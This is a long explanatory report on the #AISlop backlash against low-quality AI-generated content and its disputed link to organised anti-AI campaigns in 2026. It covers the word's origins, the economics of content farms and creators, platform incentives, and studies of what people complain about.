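# The #AISlop backlash and the anti-AI movement of 2026

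## What AI slop is, and what was claimed about it in June 2026

"AI slop" is a derogatory term for AI-generated content, usually mass-produced, that its audience sees as low in effort, quality or meaning. Well-known examples include pictures of Jesus merged with a shrimp, soap operas about cats with human fingers, and office reports that read smoothly but lack substance. In the #AISlop backlash, people complain about such content under hashtags including #AISlop, and mock or shame those who make, pay for or spread it.

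The anti-AI movement is distinct from the backlash and consists of the organisations, campaigns and local groups that act together to stop, slow or restrict AI. Someone who types "slop" under a soft-drink advertisement takes part in the backlash without joining the movement. In June 2026 the news site IBTimes UK linked the two, claiming that scattered anger online was turning into organised campaigns with political influence. The causal claim is plausible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the headline suggests.

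### Where the word came from

Li and Banks (2026), information studies researchers at Syracuse University, trace "slop" to about 1400 and to Old English words for dung and slime in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*. According to the American dictionary publisher Merriam-Webster's announcement *2025 Word of the Year* (2025), the word meant soft mud by the 1700s. In the 1800s it came to mean the kind of food waste farmers feed to pigs, and then rubbish generally. It became an internet insult before generative AI. Li and Banks searched archives of the anonymous message board 4chan and found no use of the term before February 2010. Over the next decade, forum posters applied it to films and other culture that they thought lazy and interchangeable.

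DALL·E 2, Midjourney and Stable Diffusion, programs that turn a written description into a picture, came out in 2022. Forum users then applied the insult to the pictures. The contempt is older than the technology, because people had already been making the same complaint about human studios.

The word reached a wider public in the first half of 2024. That May, O'Toole (2024) collected dated examples in *Word*, a message to the American Dialect Society's mailing list. In the earliest, a *Rolling Stone* article of 27 January 2024, the journalist Robert Evans called "synthetic information" a fancy term for AI-generated slop. On 6 May, a poet and technologist who writes on X as "deepfates" observed that "slop" was becoming the term for unwanted AI content, much as "spam" became the term for unwanted email.

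Simon Willison, a British programmer with a widely read blog, took up the comparison two days later in *Slop is the new name for unwanted AI-generated content* (Willison, 2024). He described himself as a big proponent of language models, but he considered it rude to publish machine output that nobody has reviewed. He kept the word for material "mindlessly generated and thrust upon someone who didn't ask for it", and added that not all AI content is slop, just as not all promotion is spam. His example was an AI-generated Microsoft travel guide that recommended the Ottawa Food Bank to tourists. In *19th May 2024*, a short blog entry repeating comments he had made to the *Guardian*, Willison argued that before people had the word "spam", it was not clear to everyone that sending unwanted marketing messages was bad behaviour. He hoped the word "slop" would make the same thing clear about publishing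 unreviewed AI content.

Cambridge Dictionary added an AI-related sense of "slop" in June 2025. Australia's Macquarie Dictionary made "AI slop" its word of the year that November, and Merriam-Webster chose "slop" in December, defining it as low-quality digital content "produced usually in quantity by means of artificial intelligence". The American Dialect Society also picked "slop" in its annual vote on 9 January 2026, in which more than three hundred people took part. *2025 Word of the Year is "slop"* (Zimmer, 2026) reports that the society had considered "AI slop" a year earlier, and that by 2025 "slop" could stand alone because listeners supplied the "AI" themselves. Merriam-Webster's editors found the tone of the word "less fearful, more mocking" than other talk about AI, whereas some of the campaigns of 2026 are about fear.

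By then people were coining new words from "slop". Making Science Public's *From sloppers to slopocalypse* (2026), a blog post updated through the year, lists dozens of them, including "workslop" for hollow office documents, "slopper" for a person who asks a chatbot about everything, "slopaganda" and "Microslop". Its author, who had earlier studied the "carbon" vocabulary of climate politics, such as "carbon offset", says that governments, companies and advocacy groups coined most of the carbon terms, whereas users, creators and critics improvised the slop terms. The list is one person's collection, not a systematic count, but it suggests that the backlash's vocabulary did not come from an organised campaign.

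Popularity has also broadened the word's meaning. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* notes that people increasingly apply it to "all things AI", a use that Willison and deepfates had both ruled out. A person who uses the word in the narrow sense can loathe slop and still use a chatbot all day, as Willison does, whereas the broad sense amounts to a rejection of AI itself. The #AISlop tag alone therefore doesn't show whether someone opposes AI or only slop.

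### What slop has in common

Scholars have not produced a definition that separates slop from everything else, and some doubt that one is possible. *Why Slop Matters* (Kommers, Duede and colleagues, 2026), a paper by nine researchers in Britain and the United States, treats slop as a family of things that resemble one another but have no sharp boundary around them, and names three typical properties.

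- **Superficial competence.** The content has a finish that would take real skill to achieve without AI, and little substance, craft or intent to communicate lies beneath it. An AI-written memo has good grammar. Even the shrimp Jesus is photorealistic.
- **Asymmetric effort.** A simple prompt replaces nearly all the work that the same output would otherwise require. The maker may still take some trouble, for instance by trying several prompts to get a particular effect.
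- **Mass producibility.** The content suits a digital system that can produce and distribute it at scale. A single piece may be meant for one viewer, but the process behind it can turn out any number more.

By this account, slop varies in how far it serves a practical purpose, how closely it is tailored to a particular person, and how surreal it is. It includes things as different as a padded sales report and a video of one's uncle dancing on the moon.

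The second property is hard to judge in practice, because a viewer sees only the picture and has to guess at the labour, and people guess wrong. *Measuring AI "Slop" in Text* (Shaib, Chakrabarty and colleagues, 2025) points out that readers can take a text for slop when no AI produced it, while plenty of AI text does not strike them as slop. It also reports that capable language models could not reliably identify slop. The amount of slop on the internet is therefore hard to measure reliably. For a study of the backlash, though, perception is the right measure, since people get angry at what they take to be slop.

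Li and Banks analysed 516 posts and comments containing the phrase "AI slop" from six Reddit forums, written between January 2023 and October 2025. They defined the term as "audience-contested AI-generated content characterized by constitutional defects and enabled by platform logics". "Constitutional defects" are flaws in the content itself, such as fused limbs or an incoherent plot. "Platform logics" are the rules by which sites such as TikTok and YouTube promote content and, in many cases, pay its makers. On this reading, the Reddit users are angry at the company that showed them the content as well as the person who typed the prompt.

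Kommers and colleagues view slop more favourably than most who write about it. They argue that people want more specialised content than human makers can supply at an affordable price, and that AI brings the cost of producing the rest close to zero. They also recall the critic Clement Greenberg, who in 1939 condemned cheap commercial "kitsch" and singled out Tin Pan Alley songs and the illustrator Norman Rockwell. Those songs are now known as the Great American Songbook, and Rockwell has a museum devoted to his work. The comparison is a fair warning to critics, but it shows only that they have misjudged cheap culture before. Li and Banks cite other scholars who reply that this defence overlooks slop's social harms and the damage to creative communities.

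The defence does explain why slop has a large audience. Li and Banks describe a one-minute AI video, viewed 186.5 million times, in which a ginger cat loses his love to a rich white cat with a car. Some viewers were surely appalled, and automated accounts may have inflated the count. But the video would not have drawn so many views if the public simply hated slop, so the backlash is only one part of the public's response.

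### What IBTimes UK reported

IBTimes UK's *From #AISlop to Parliament* describes "scattered backlash" against AI on TikTok, Instagram and X as now "consolidating into organised online campaigns with growing political reach". It says that videos critical of AI regularly attract millions of views and that hashtags such as #AntiAI, #AISlop and #StopAI circulate through reposts and commentary. It presents three campaigns as the most visible results.

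The first is Pull the Plug, which IBTimes UK calls a grassroots campaign for tighter oversight of AI systems. The evidence for its reach is video clips. One, which had more than 300,000 views, shows a humanoid robot in a role-play scene "shooting" a person with a fake gun. Another, which had more than 2.2 million likes, is a TikTok compilation about the chatbot Grok being used to make deepfake images of people without their consent. The second is Stealing Isn't Innovation, a statement against AI companies training their systems on copyrighted work without permission or payment. About 800 people have signed it, including members of the rock band R.E.M. The last is ControlAI, an organisation that wants stronger safeguards on advanced AI and reports support from more than 100 British parliamentarians of several parties. One of them is Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

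All of this may be accurate, but it does not prove the main claim. IBTimes UK describes the hashtags and the campaigns without showing a link between them. It does not say when the campaigns were founded, so a reader cannot tell whether they came before or after the anger. It cites no founder who began as a furious commenter and no member who joined through a hashtag. It also gives no evidence for the reverse explanation, that coordinated campaigns stirred up the backlash.

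The numbers are also weak evidence because IBTimes UK gives no count for #AISlop or the other two tags, only figures for individual videos. Neither of the two clips is about slop. One is about a robot that might hurt somebody, and the other is about sexual and personal abuse using AI images, where the complaint is not about poor quality. The word "slop" appears in the article only inside the hashtag. The video of the heartbroken ginger cat drew about six hundred times as many views as the robot clip, which IBTimes UK presents as a reference point in debates on AI safety.

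Pull the Plug is also a poor example of scattered criticism becoming organised, which is how IBTimes UK presents it. The article says the campaign's "real presence" is in the circulation of posts "rather than formal structures", and a few paragraphs later calls it decentralised. If that is right, little has consolidated. The campaign may have organisers, meetings and a structure, but the article does not describe them, so readers cannot use it to test the claim.

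None of the three campaigns is mainly about slop, and any of them could succeed completely without changing social media feeds much. An image generator trained entirely on licensed pictures could still produce millions of images of shrimp Jesus. Strict safeguards on the most advanced systems would not necessarily affect the cheaper ones that make cat videos. Labelling is the measure in the article that comes closest to addressing the complaint about slop. TikTok now marks some AI-generated media, and China requires clear labels. IBTimes UK presents both as responses to the growing visibility of AI content and credits neither to a campaign.

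The article establishes only that by mid-2026 there was a good deal of hostility to AI online, and that several campaigns against particular uses of AI involved well-known people or politicians. Social science research can help with the question of whether one produced the other, though most of it is about earlier movements.

### How online anger might become a movement

In 2012, the political scientists W. Lance Bennett and Alexandra Segerberg gave the name "connective action" to collective action that spreads through personal sharing online, with little or no central organisation. They started from the old problem that everyone on a protest's side benefits if it succeeds, including those who stayed at home, so each person has a reason to leave the work to others. Organisations traditionally solved this by recruiting members, agreeing a common message and pressing people to turn up. Bennett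 and Segerberg argued that digital networks can do much of the same work with far fewer resources. People pass on a simple phrase that each can fit to their own life, such as "We are the 99 percent" from the Occupy protests of 2011, and sharing it is itself a way of taking part. Bennett and Segerberg also allowed for mixed cases, in which organisations stay in the background and supply tools.

"AI slop" suits this pattern. The phrase is short and funny, it requires no membership, and both an illustrator who has lost commissions and a cook tired of fake recipes can use it. If connective action is the right model here, the complaint should have spread first, among people with no common organisation, and any campaigns that followed should be loose and should have taken their slogans and demands from the posters. But the theory does not require campaigns to follow, so a backlash will not necessarily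 end up "consolidating". Thousands of people who separately jeer at an advertisement until its owner withdraws it have already acted together, and they may see no reason to found an organisation.

Resource mobilisation theory instead explains movements by the resources available to them. McCarthy and Zald (1977), in *Resource Mobilization and Social Movements*, objected that fellow sociologists explained movements by the strength of people's grievances, although several studies had found little connection between the two. They were willing to assume that any society always holds enough discontent to support a movement, provided that someone organises it effectively and it can draw on the power and resources of an established elite. On this view, the supply of money, labour, skill and existing networks varies and needs explaining. Their best example is Medicare, the American health insurance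 programme for older people. Pensioners needed help with medical bills, but that need alone had not organised them. They formed groups to lobby for Medicare only after the legislation had reached Congress, and a lobbying body set up by the trade union federation AFL-CIO did the organising.

McCarthy and Zald went further and suggested that "issue entrepreneurs" can define grievances and even create them. *Soc 924*, a later course reading list from the University of Wisconsin–Madison, describes some of the paper's hypotheses as clearly wrong and others as quite useful. One of the useful parts is the distinction between adherents, who believe in a movement's goals, and constituents, who give it time or money. In this theory, an organisation's main job is to turn adherents into constituents. Applied to AI, the theory would predict campaigns wherever there were funders, experienced organisers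 or professional bodies, regardless of how much people complained on TikTok. People who hate slop would matter as possible recruits. The organisers might well have been at work before the hashtag caught on, and on different issues.

The history of #BlackLivesMatter offers some support for both theories. In *Beyond the Hashtags*, Freelon, McIlwain and Clark (2016) studied 40.8 million tweets and interviewed 40 activists and allies. They distinguished the hashtag from the organisation and the wider movement against police violence, which share its name. Alicia Garza, Patrisse Cullors and Opal Tometi created the hashtag in July 2013, after a jury acquitted the man who had killed Trayvon Martin, an unarmed Black teenager. Hardly anyone used it for a year. Freelon and colleagues counted 48 public tweets with the tag in June 2014 and 398 in July. In August a police officer killed Michael Brown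 in Ferguson, Missouri, protests followed, and the count rose to 52,288. Such thousandfold growth in two months is typical of connective action.

Building the organisation took more than a hashtag. All three founders already worked for advocacy groups, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *3 Women and a Hashtag* (2016). Tometi was executive director of the Black Alliance for Just Immigration, and the other two held posts at a human rights centre and a domestic workers' alliance. *Meet the Woman Behind #BlackLivesMatter* (2015) reports that Cullors and a fellow activist, Darnell Moore, led the coordination of a ride that took more than 500 people to Ferguson. Garza wrote in New Politics that the three had built the "infrastructure" that carried the slogan beyond the internet and into street protest. The organisation with local chapters came later still. The hashtag preceded the movement,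 and the people who coined it built the organisation, but they were professionals with contacts, and it took a killing to start both the hashtag and the protests.

### Three checks on the claim

This report calls the idea that the organised anti-AI movement began with the online backlash the "seed claim". Alternatively, the backlash may have supplied people and slogans to organisations that others had founded, or the backlash and the movement may have developed side by side with little contact. Three checks help to tell these explanations apart.

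**Did the backlash come first?** Use of the word "slop" roughly dates the backlash. It appeared on forums after the image generators of 2022 and reached a wider public from May 2024. People objected to AI images before they settled on a name for them, so the fair comparison is between an organisation's founding and the start of the complaint, not only the hashtag. An organisation older than the complaint cannot have grown out of it. But coming first doesn't by itself show that the backlash caused the movement, because both could have a common cause, as the Ferguson protests and the surge in #BlackLivesMatter did. Worry about jobs, for example, could increase both mockery of AI and membership of campaigns against it.

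**Did people from the backlash found the organisations or join them?** Answering this requires evidence about what the founders did before, where the money came from, and how marchers and members first heard of the campaign. The seed claim is much stronger if people from the backlash set up the organisations. If they joined later at the invitation of existing organisers, the backlash was a source of recruits.

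**Do the organisations pursue its complaints?** An organisation that grew out of anger at slop should demand measures against it, such as labels, filters or an end to payments for slop. Demands are stronger evidence than slogans, since any competent campaigner will use a popular word. Some matches will be partial. For example, artists' anger about training data appears in both comment threads and the Stealing Isn't Innovation statement.

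#BlackLivesMatter passes all three checks, even though its founders brought resources of their own, so a movement can have an online seed and experienced organisers at once. The anti-AI campaigns need not all give the same result. A musicians' petition, a lobbying group at Westminster and a residents' association fighting a data centre (a building full of computers that train and run AI models) have different founders and different grievances, and the seed claim could hold for one of them and fail for the others.

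## How AI slop is made, paid for and recommended

Much of the AI slop on social media is made for money. A creator asks a chatbot for ideas that are likely to draw engagement (likes, comments and shares), enters them into an image or video generator, and posts the results in bulk, often across many pages or channels. The platform's recommendation system, which chooses the posts each user sees, shows a few of them to a large audience. The creator then collects a payment from the platform, a share of advertising revenue or a commission on sales, and makes more of whatever worked. One Kenyan creator told *New York* magazine about asking ChatGPT for ten prompts for pictures of Jesus that would bring high engagement on Facebook, then pasting them into Midjourney.

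Content farms, which publish large amounts of cheap material to earn advertising or platform payments, existed long before image generators. In 2016, teenagers in Macedonia wrote sensational fake news about American politics, and Facebook's recommendation system helped them draw readers to websites full of Google advertisements. Content farms that use AI have the same business model, but they no longer need people to do most of the work.

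### Shrimp Jesus

Pictures of Jesus were among the first AI images to spread widely on Facebook. According to *Why Do Christians Love AI Slop*, an article on the technology news site 404 Media, they began with Jesus appearing on a beach and became increasingly ridiculous, eventually including "Shrimp Jesus". Creators probably didn't plan this. If strange pictures attract more comments than ordinary ones, people who copy successful posts will end up making strange pictures.

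The best study of these pages, DiResta and Goldstein's *How Spammers and Scammers Leverage AI-Generated Images on Facebook for Audience Growth* (March 2024), examined 120 Facebook pages that had each posted at least 50 AI images. The median page had 71,000 followers. Only 10 of the pages posted pictures of Jesus, while at least 43 posted houses or cabins, 25 posted children and 17 posted wood carvings. One picture, which drew 209,000 engagements, showed Jesus as a crab, worshipped by other crabs, above the caption "Made it with my own hands!" The caption doesn't fit the picture, but other pages were using it successfully on fake carvings and ice sculptures, so someone had probably reused it.

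Some operators started with an audience somebody else had built. Of the 120 pages, 46 had changed their names, and the old name often referred to a completely different subject. The page "Life Nature" had belonged to a touring band and had about 9,400 followers. The band's booking agent said the page had been hacked. After the new operators renamed it in December 2023, it gained more than 300,000 followers in a week, which DiResta and Goldstein considered suspicious.

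Facebook had been showing people more posts from pages they did not follow, partly to compete with TikTok. Such posts made up 8% of what people viewed in their feeds in the second quarter of 2021 and 24% in the third quarter of 2023. An AI picture could therefore reach millions of people who did not follow the page that posted it. One image of a kitchen, with small abnormalities in the stove knobs, reached 40 million views. DiResta and Goldstein suspected that Facebook's recommendation system promoted these images because they drew engagement, but they could not inspect the system to check.

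Some of the pages made money through a link in the first comment to a website crowded with advertisements. Others offered to sell products that did not exist. Facebook also paid some creators directly through a bonus scheme for popular posts. In August 2024, 404 Media's *Where Facebook's AI Slop Comes From* described a Hindi-language YouTube tutorial by Gyan Abhishek on how to earn the bonus with AI pictures of starving people and houses shaped like roosters. Abhishek advised aiming at Americans, because advertisers pay more to reach them. Creators in India, Vietnam and the Philippines followed this kind of advice.

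It is unclear how much they earned. Abhishek claimed that Facebook paid $100 per 1,000 likes, whereas another YouTube tutor said it was $3 to $10, as Futurism reported. A picture with 700 likes would earn $70 at the first rate and about $2 to $7 at the second. Tutors gain an audience by making the work sound profitable, which is a reason to distrust the higher figure.

Pixel Envy's *Elon Musk-Themed A.I. Slop* quotes the 404 Media reporter Jason Koebler on how these creators, who had no particular attachment to religion, moved from Jesus and dream homes to inspirational stories about Elon Musk. Some content farms have since found a market for anti-AI images.

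### Fruit Love Island and the supplement sellers

By 2026 people were using the same approach to make serial dramas. AI videos of talking fruit began circulating on TikTok in February, when an account started posting about a strawberry's affair with her aubergine boss. In March another account started *Fruit Love Island*, a parody of the dating show *Love Island*. The Express Tribune (2026) reported that the account posted 19 episodes in nine days, each two to four minutes long, and gained more than 3.2 million followers. The episodes drew nearly 300 million views in total, or roughly 16 million each. The Canadian broadcaster CBC reported that the scripts probably came from a customised version of ChatGPT that writes text ready to paste into a video generator.

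The series ended on 28 March. According to UMSU, the University of Melbourne's student union, the creator blamed harassment and lost revenue. *Wow, what have we become?*, an article from the Australian school WCC, says that TikTok had removed half of the account's videos after users reported it. If so, the backlash reduced one creator's income, although many more people had watched the show than complained about it.

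Other TikTok creators earn a commission when a viewer buys through the link on their video. 404 Media's *Inside an AI TikTok Shop Slop Factory That Shills Supplements*, published in July 2026, describes Harry Chang, a New Zealander who promoted a supplement brand called Rosabella. Chang copied a script from another account and changed it slightly. He generated two women with Google's Veo 3 and a tool called HeyGen, gave one of them a synthetic voice, and joined the pieces in an editing program. The video had 1.3 million views.

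A company linked to the Rosabella brand advertised for a video editor to make ten AI videos a day from preset scripts. Humann, a competitor, is suing Rosabella's owner, Ambrosia Brands, alleging that Ambrosia coached creators to make ads featuring fictitious doctors. Ambrosia replies that Humann has not shown that Ambrosia caused or contributed to the creators' actions.

### What a creator can earn

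The most detailed accounts of slop income come from the people earning it. *This 22-year-old college dropout* (Roytburg, 2025), a *Fortune* article, profiles Adavia Davis, who runs five YouTube channels. The most lucrative offers six-hour history documentaries for people to fall asleep to. AI tools produce the scripts, pictures and narration, and a video can cost as little as $60. Davis reported about 2 million views a day, and monthly revenue of $40,000 to $60,000 against running costs of about $6,500. Roytburg saw payout records that supported the revenue figure, which works out to between $0.67 and $1.00 per thousand views.

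The example below applies those figures to an imaginary smaller creator.

| Quantity | Figure | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of one video | $60 | Sourced: Roytburg's lowest figure |
| Payment per thousand views | $0.83 | Calculated: middle of the range from Davis's figures |
| Videos posted in a month | 100 | Assumed |
| Videos that take off | 10 | Assumed |
| Views of each video that takes off | 1,000,000 | Assumed |
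| Views of each of the others | 2,000 | Assumed |

The creator spends $6,000. The ten successful videos bring in $8,300 and the other ninety about $150 in total, for a profit of roughly $2,450. With seven successes, the creator would about break even. If people wrote and edited the videos, at a cost of $600 each, the creator would need 73 successes in every hundred to break even. When videos are cheap to make, a creator can profit even if most of them fail, and so has little reason to spend longer on any one video.

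Sales may pay much better than advertising. Chang said the supplement video made $67,420, or about $52 per thousand views, more than fifty times Davis's rate. But Chang teaches other people to make such videos, and Davis sells an online course, so both have a reason to advertise their success. Profits may not last. After Davis published a video explaining how the sleep documentaries were made, scores of imitators appeared within days. Davis expects large media companies to squeeze out individual creators from about 2027.

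Advice on making money from AI slop has itself become a product. A researcher whose lab studies toddlers' viewing told the American think tank Brookings (2026) about YouTube tutorials on using AI to make "tons of money off of kids' attention."

### How much slop there is

Nobody has measured slop across the whole internet. The available figures cover particular feeds, websites and services, and most come from companies that sell something related.

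The usual source for YouTube is Kapwing's *AI Slop Report*, which uses data from October 2025. Kapwing opened a new account and recorded the first 500 videos in its feed of Shorts, YouTube's short vertical videos. It classed 104 of them (21%) as AI-generated and 165 (33%) as "brainrot", meaning nonsensical, compulsive viewing that may or may not involve AI. This was one account on one occasion, so another new user might see a very different mix. Kapwing says it cannot tell whether the recommendation system favours such videos or people simply upload a lot of them.

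Kapwing also looked at the 100 top trending channels in every country. *More than 20% of videos shown to new YouTube users*, a news report on the study, says that 278 of the 15,000 channels, fewer than 2%, posted only AI slop. Together they had 63 billion views and about $117 million a year in revenue, according to estimates from Social Blade, a site that tracks channel statistics. For the most-viewed slop channel, an Indian one about a realistic monkey, the revenue estimate works out at about $2 per thousand views, at least double what Davis's figures imply. At Davis's rate, the total for all 278 channels would be nearer $40–60 million. The Decoder's *One in five YouTube Shorts shown to new users is AI-generated slop* points out that Kapwing sells AI-powered video tools. The study is good publicity for the company, though exaggerating the amount of slop would not obviously help it.

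In *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, a *New York Times* investigation from March 2026, Lajka reported on more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. Reporters played popular children's programmes in a private browser and then scrolled through the recommended Shorts for 15 minutes at a time. In one session, after a video from the cartoon channel CoComelon, more than 40% of the Shorts appeared to contain AI-generated visuals. People often misquote this figure, which applies only to that session and not to everything YouTube recommends to children. The reporters checked each video by hand and with an AI detector, and the newspaper, unlike Kapwing, does not sell video tools.

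Lajka also spoke to one of the creators, Syeda Jaria Hassan, a former Montessori teacher in Pakistan who makes AI cartoons full-time. When Lajka asked whether the effects distract children, Hassan answered that children's television had relied on such effects for years.

The advertising-verification company DoubleVerify found a network of more than 200 websites that looked like independent lifestyle blogs. *Inside an AI Slop Factory* (Nagornov, Geles and Bader, 2026) named the network AutoBait. Its operators had accidentally left their prompts visible in the sites' code. They prompt a language model for a slideshow with the most shocking items first, then for instructions that an image generator can turn into what looks like a casual phone photo. Each slide costs about 4 cents to make and can carry eight advertisements, so the longest slideshows, at 56 slides, cost about $2.24 and can carry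 448 advertisements. Assuming advertisers pay $1 per thousand advertisements shown, five people clicking through to the end would cover the cost of making one of these slideshows, though not any money spent to attract them.

AutoBait shows how cheaply one operation can run, but not what share of websites are slop. DoubleVerify's *The Rise of AI-Generated Slop Sites* (2025) describes a separate network of over 200 sites. DoubleVerify sells advertisers a product called AI SlopStopper, which keeps their ads off such sites.

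The best data is on music, because the French streaming service Deezer scans everything people upload. Its software looks for traces, usually inaudible, that music generators leave in the sound. Deezer says in *AI music has surpassed 50% of new music uploads* (2026) that the software misses about 2 in 1,000 AI tracks and wrongly flags fewer than 1 in 10,000 human ones. Errors that small would hardly change the totals. Deezer licenses the software to other companies, so it benefits when they worry about AI music.

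The latest figures, from October, show Deezer receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, which made up more than half of all uploads on peak days (Wendel, 2026, *AI music toggle lets users filter content*). These tracks account for only 1–3% of listening, partly because Deezer keeps them out of its recommendations. Deezer also found that up to 85% of their plays in 2025 were fraudulent, compared with 8% across its whole catalogue. Uploaders arrange these fake plays to collect royalties, so they don't need a human audience. If the 2025 fraud rate still holds, genuine listening to AI tracks could be less than half a percent of all plays.

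Many people have AI music in their playlists without knowing it. In November, Wendel (2026) reported in *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* that nearly 57% of the 53,000 people who joined Deezer in October already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the company's survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. Many of these listeners evidently noticed nothing wrong with the tracks, so Deezer's count of AI music doesn't measure how much of it is slop. Obvious errors, such as a six-legged horse in a nursery rhyme, are much easier to spot and complain about.

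### Why platforms paid for it

Platforms sell advertisers their users' attention, and slop can hold attention as well as anything else. Platforms were already paying for popular posts before AI made such posts easy to produce. As Li and Banks describe it, TikTok's Creator Rewards Program pays mainly for virality, and as of August 2026 its threshold was 100,000 views in the previous 30 days. Sherwood News' *Meta, like Twitter, is also paying people to generate AI slop* describes the same problem with Twitter's revenue sharing.

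Several of these companies also wanted people to use their own generators. Google put Veo 3 into YouTube Shorts, and YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, said more than a million channels had used its AI tools in December 2025, according to Maxwell School's *Thorson Weighs In on How People Feel About AI ‘Slop’* (2026). TikTok's original owner, ByteDance, has a video generator called Seedance. In late September 2025, Meta launched Vibes, a feed of only short AI videos. Days later, OpenAI released its Sora app, which combined a video generator with a similar feed. By November, Sora videos of American immigration raids were also going viral on Facebook, according to a headline on 404 Media's *AI Slop* page. OpenAI decided to close the app barely six months after its launch as it shifted towards business tools, according to The Standard's *AI generated Fruit Love Island takes TikTok by storm*.

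Advertisers, however, gave YouTube a reason to limit slop. Kapwing notes that the company worries about brands objecting to their advertisements appearing beside it. Mohan has tried to satisfy both sides. He told *Wired* that a video that is 75% AI-generated is no better or worse than one that is 5% AI-generated, and later made managing AI slop a priority for 2026. Meta has been less apologetic. Li and Banks cite a Facebook vice president, Jagjit Chawla, who said that Facebook treats slop the same as content made by people.

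This policy relies on users to signal what they dislike, but their complaints may register as interest. Facebook's engagement counts add up reactions, comments and shares, so a comment that says "slop" raises the total just as praise does. DiResta and Goldstein found more AI images in their own feeds after they had clicked on some for their research. Davis has deliberately misspelled words on screen so that viewers would stop to correct them, because the extra viewing time earns money. None of these sources measures how much the backlash has added to slop's reach, but some people who mock slop have probably helped its creators make money.

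## What people object to when they call something slop

Someone who types "slop" under a video may be objecting to a cat with human fingers, to a lie, to cruelty, to the use of AI at all, or to the platform that put the video in the feed. These complaints need different remedies. A better video generator would fix the fingers but make the lie more convincing. The mix of complaints also matters for the seed claim, because one way to check that claim is to see whether the campaigns pursue the backlash's complaints.

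Li and Banks look most closely at what people mean by "slop". Their sample of 516 posts and comments from six Reddit forums ends on 7 October 2025, a week after OpenAI released its video generator Sora 2. Li labelled each distinct idea by hand, and Banks reviewed the labels. They slightly reworded the comments they quote so that nobody could trace the posters with a search engine.

### Complaints about the content

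Many posters pointed out mistakes, such as faces that blended into one another, animals with human torsos, and a sign that read "expror" instead of "exit". They also mocked the plots, in which characters suddenly have money or come back from the dead.

A separate complaint is that AI content deceives people, which gets worse when the content is well made. One poster's parents abandoned prescribed treatments after watching AI-generated advertisements, and later fell for several scams. In October 2024, thousands of people reportedly gathered in Dublin for a nonexistent Halloween parade after a website that used AI-generated content listed it.

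Other posters were upset by what the videos showed. They described puppies left on train tracks and "kittens dunked into a blender", and one asked why so many AI slop videos were about animal abuse. Some suspected that the cute animals disguised fetish material. No real animals are harmed in making these videos, but the posters objected to cruelty as entertainment, and more realistic visuals would do little to address that.

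Some people reject a picture because a machine made it. One person replied "Good message bad execution" to an AI image about accepting transgender children, and another wanted a human artist to redraw it. The request for a human artist suggests an objection to the use of AI, though "bad execution" could just mean bad drawing. Another poster said that even the "Elsagate" videos, a wave of disturbing children's content on YouTube, had more artistry and effort than AI slop.

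### Complaints about the feed, the artists and the planet

Posters complained that they could not avoid slop. Many had deleted years of watch history and pressed the "not interested" button hundreds of times, but the videos still came back. Li and Banks point out that such buttons adjust a user's recommendations but have never let users exclude a whole category. Labels don't solve this either. TikTok, YouTube and Meta require them only when content looks realistic enough to deceive, so a soap opera with a cartoonish cat can go unlabelled.

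Artists have a more personal grievance. Michael Jones carves animals from wood with a chainsaw. AI-generated pictures circulated that copied his style and showed other people posing beside the sculptures and claiming to have made them. Jones said that carvers all over the world were missing out on credit for their work. To him, the fake carvings that DiResta and Goldstein found on Facebook would seem more harmful than they might to other viewers.

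The last complaint is about energy and water. One poster wrote, "Imagine wasting several gallons of water to trick a bunch of grandmas." The figure is a guess, and Li and Banks did not check it. Even if a single video uses very little, people make slop in bulk, so the amount used for one video is a poor guide to the total. Of all the complaints, this one is closest to the campaigns against data centres.

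### What people complained about most

Li and Banks grouped everything they had labelled into four themes.

| Theme | Times coded | What it included |
|---|---|---|
| Defects in the content | 305 | Visual errors 108, immoral scenes 92, incoherent plots 63, falsehoods 39, non-human origin 35 |
| The platforms' algorithms | 110 | Saturated feeds 43, declining platforms 41, loss of control 30, suspicious engagement 19 |
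| Resistance | 103 | Blaming someone 60, warning of harm to society 25, acting against slop 24 |
| Enjoyment or nostalgia | 80 | Enjoyment 68, nostalgia for the older internet 12 |

For most themes, the subtotals add up to more than the total, presumably because one comment could contain several complaints. The researchers counted warnings of harm to society, including worries about jobs and the environment, as a form of resistance.

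Visual errors and incoherent plots account for about half of the codes for defects. Li and Banks expect some of these complaints to fade as the generators improve. But the backlash is also about cruel scenes and unwanted recommendations, which better images alone will not eliminate.

Posters mentioned non-human origin only 35 times, which is surprisingly few given how often people now call everything AI makes "slop". This may be an undercount, because someone who thinks all AI content is worthless has no need to explain what is wrong with a particular video. When posters blamed someone, it was mostly people and companies, including video creators, advertisers and Mark Zuckerberg, rather than AI systems.

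Enjoyment came up almost three times as often as action against slop. The 24 codes for action range from blocking a channel or leaving a video halfway through to signing petitions and protesting. One poster tried to organise fellow Redditors, urging them to "be part of something bigger than yourself", but by sending feedback en masse through a platform's feedback function rather than by lobbying Parliament.

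This is thin evidence about the wider backlash. The sample is small and comes from one site, and one of the six forums, r/aifails, is devoted to AI failures, so a high count of defects is expected. The sample excludes posts that say "AI garbage" instead of "AI slop". It also ends before 2026, so it cannot show whether posters joined that year's campaigns, and people planning a march might well discuss it elsewhere. It does show that in these forums, before those campaigns, people talked much more about what was wrong with the videos than about what to do.

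### Does the label track quality?

Some people use the word only to criticize quality. In his blog post *AI slop* (2026), the American marketing writer Seth Godin applies it to a 400-page science-fiction novel whose author proudly claimed to have used no AI. Godin found the prose overwrought and the dialogue banal. If everyone used the word this way, learning whether a person or an AI made a work would not change anyone's opinion of it. Researchers can test this by showing people the same work labeled as human-made or AI-made.

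*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty* (Raj, Berg and Seamans, 2026) reports the largest set of such tests, 16 experiments in which 27,491 participants rated creative writing. People who believed that an AI model had written a text, or helped to write it, rated it lower, largely because it seemed less authentic. The average drop was 6.2%, according to *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*, an article from Berg's business school, Michigan Ross. The researchers tried presenting the AI as more human and describing the work as a collaboration, but nothing reliably removed the penalty. They collected their data between March 2023 and June 2024, so attitudes may have changed since.

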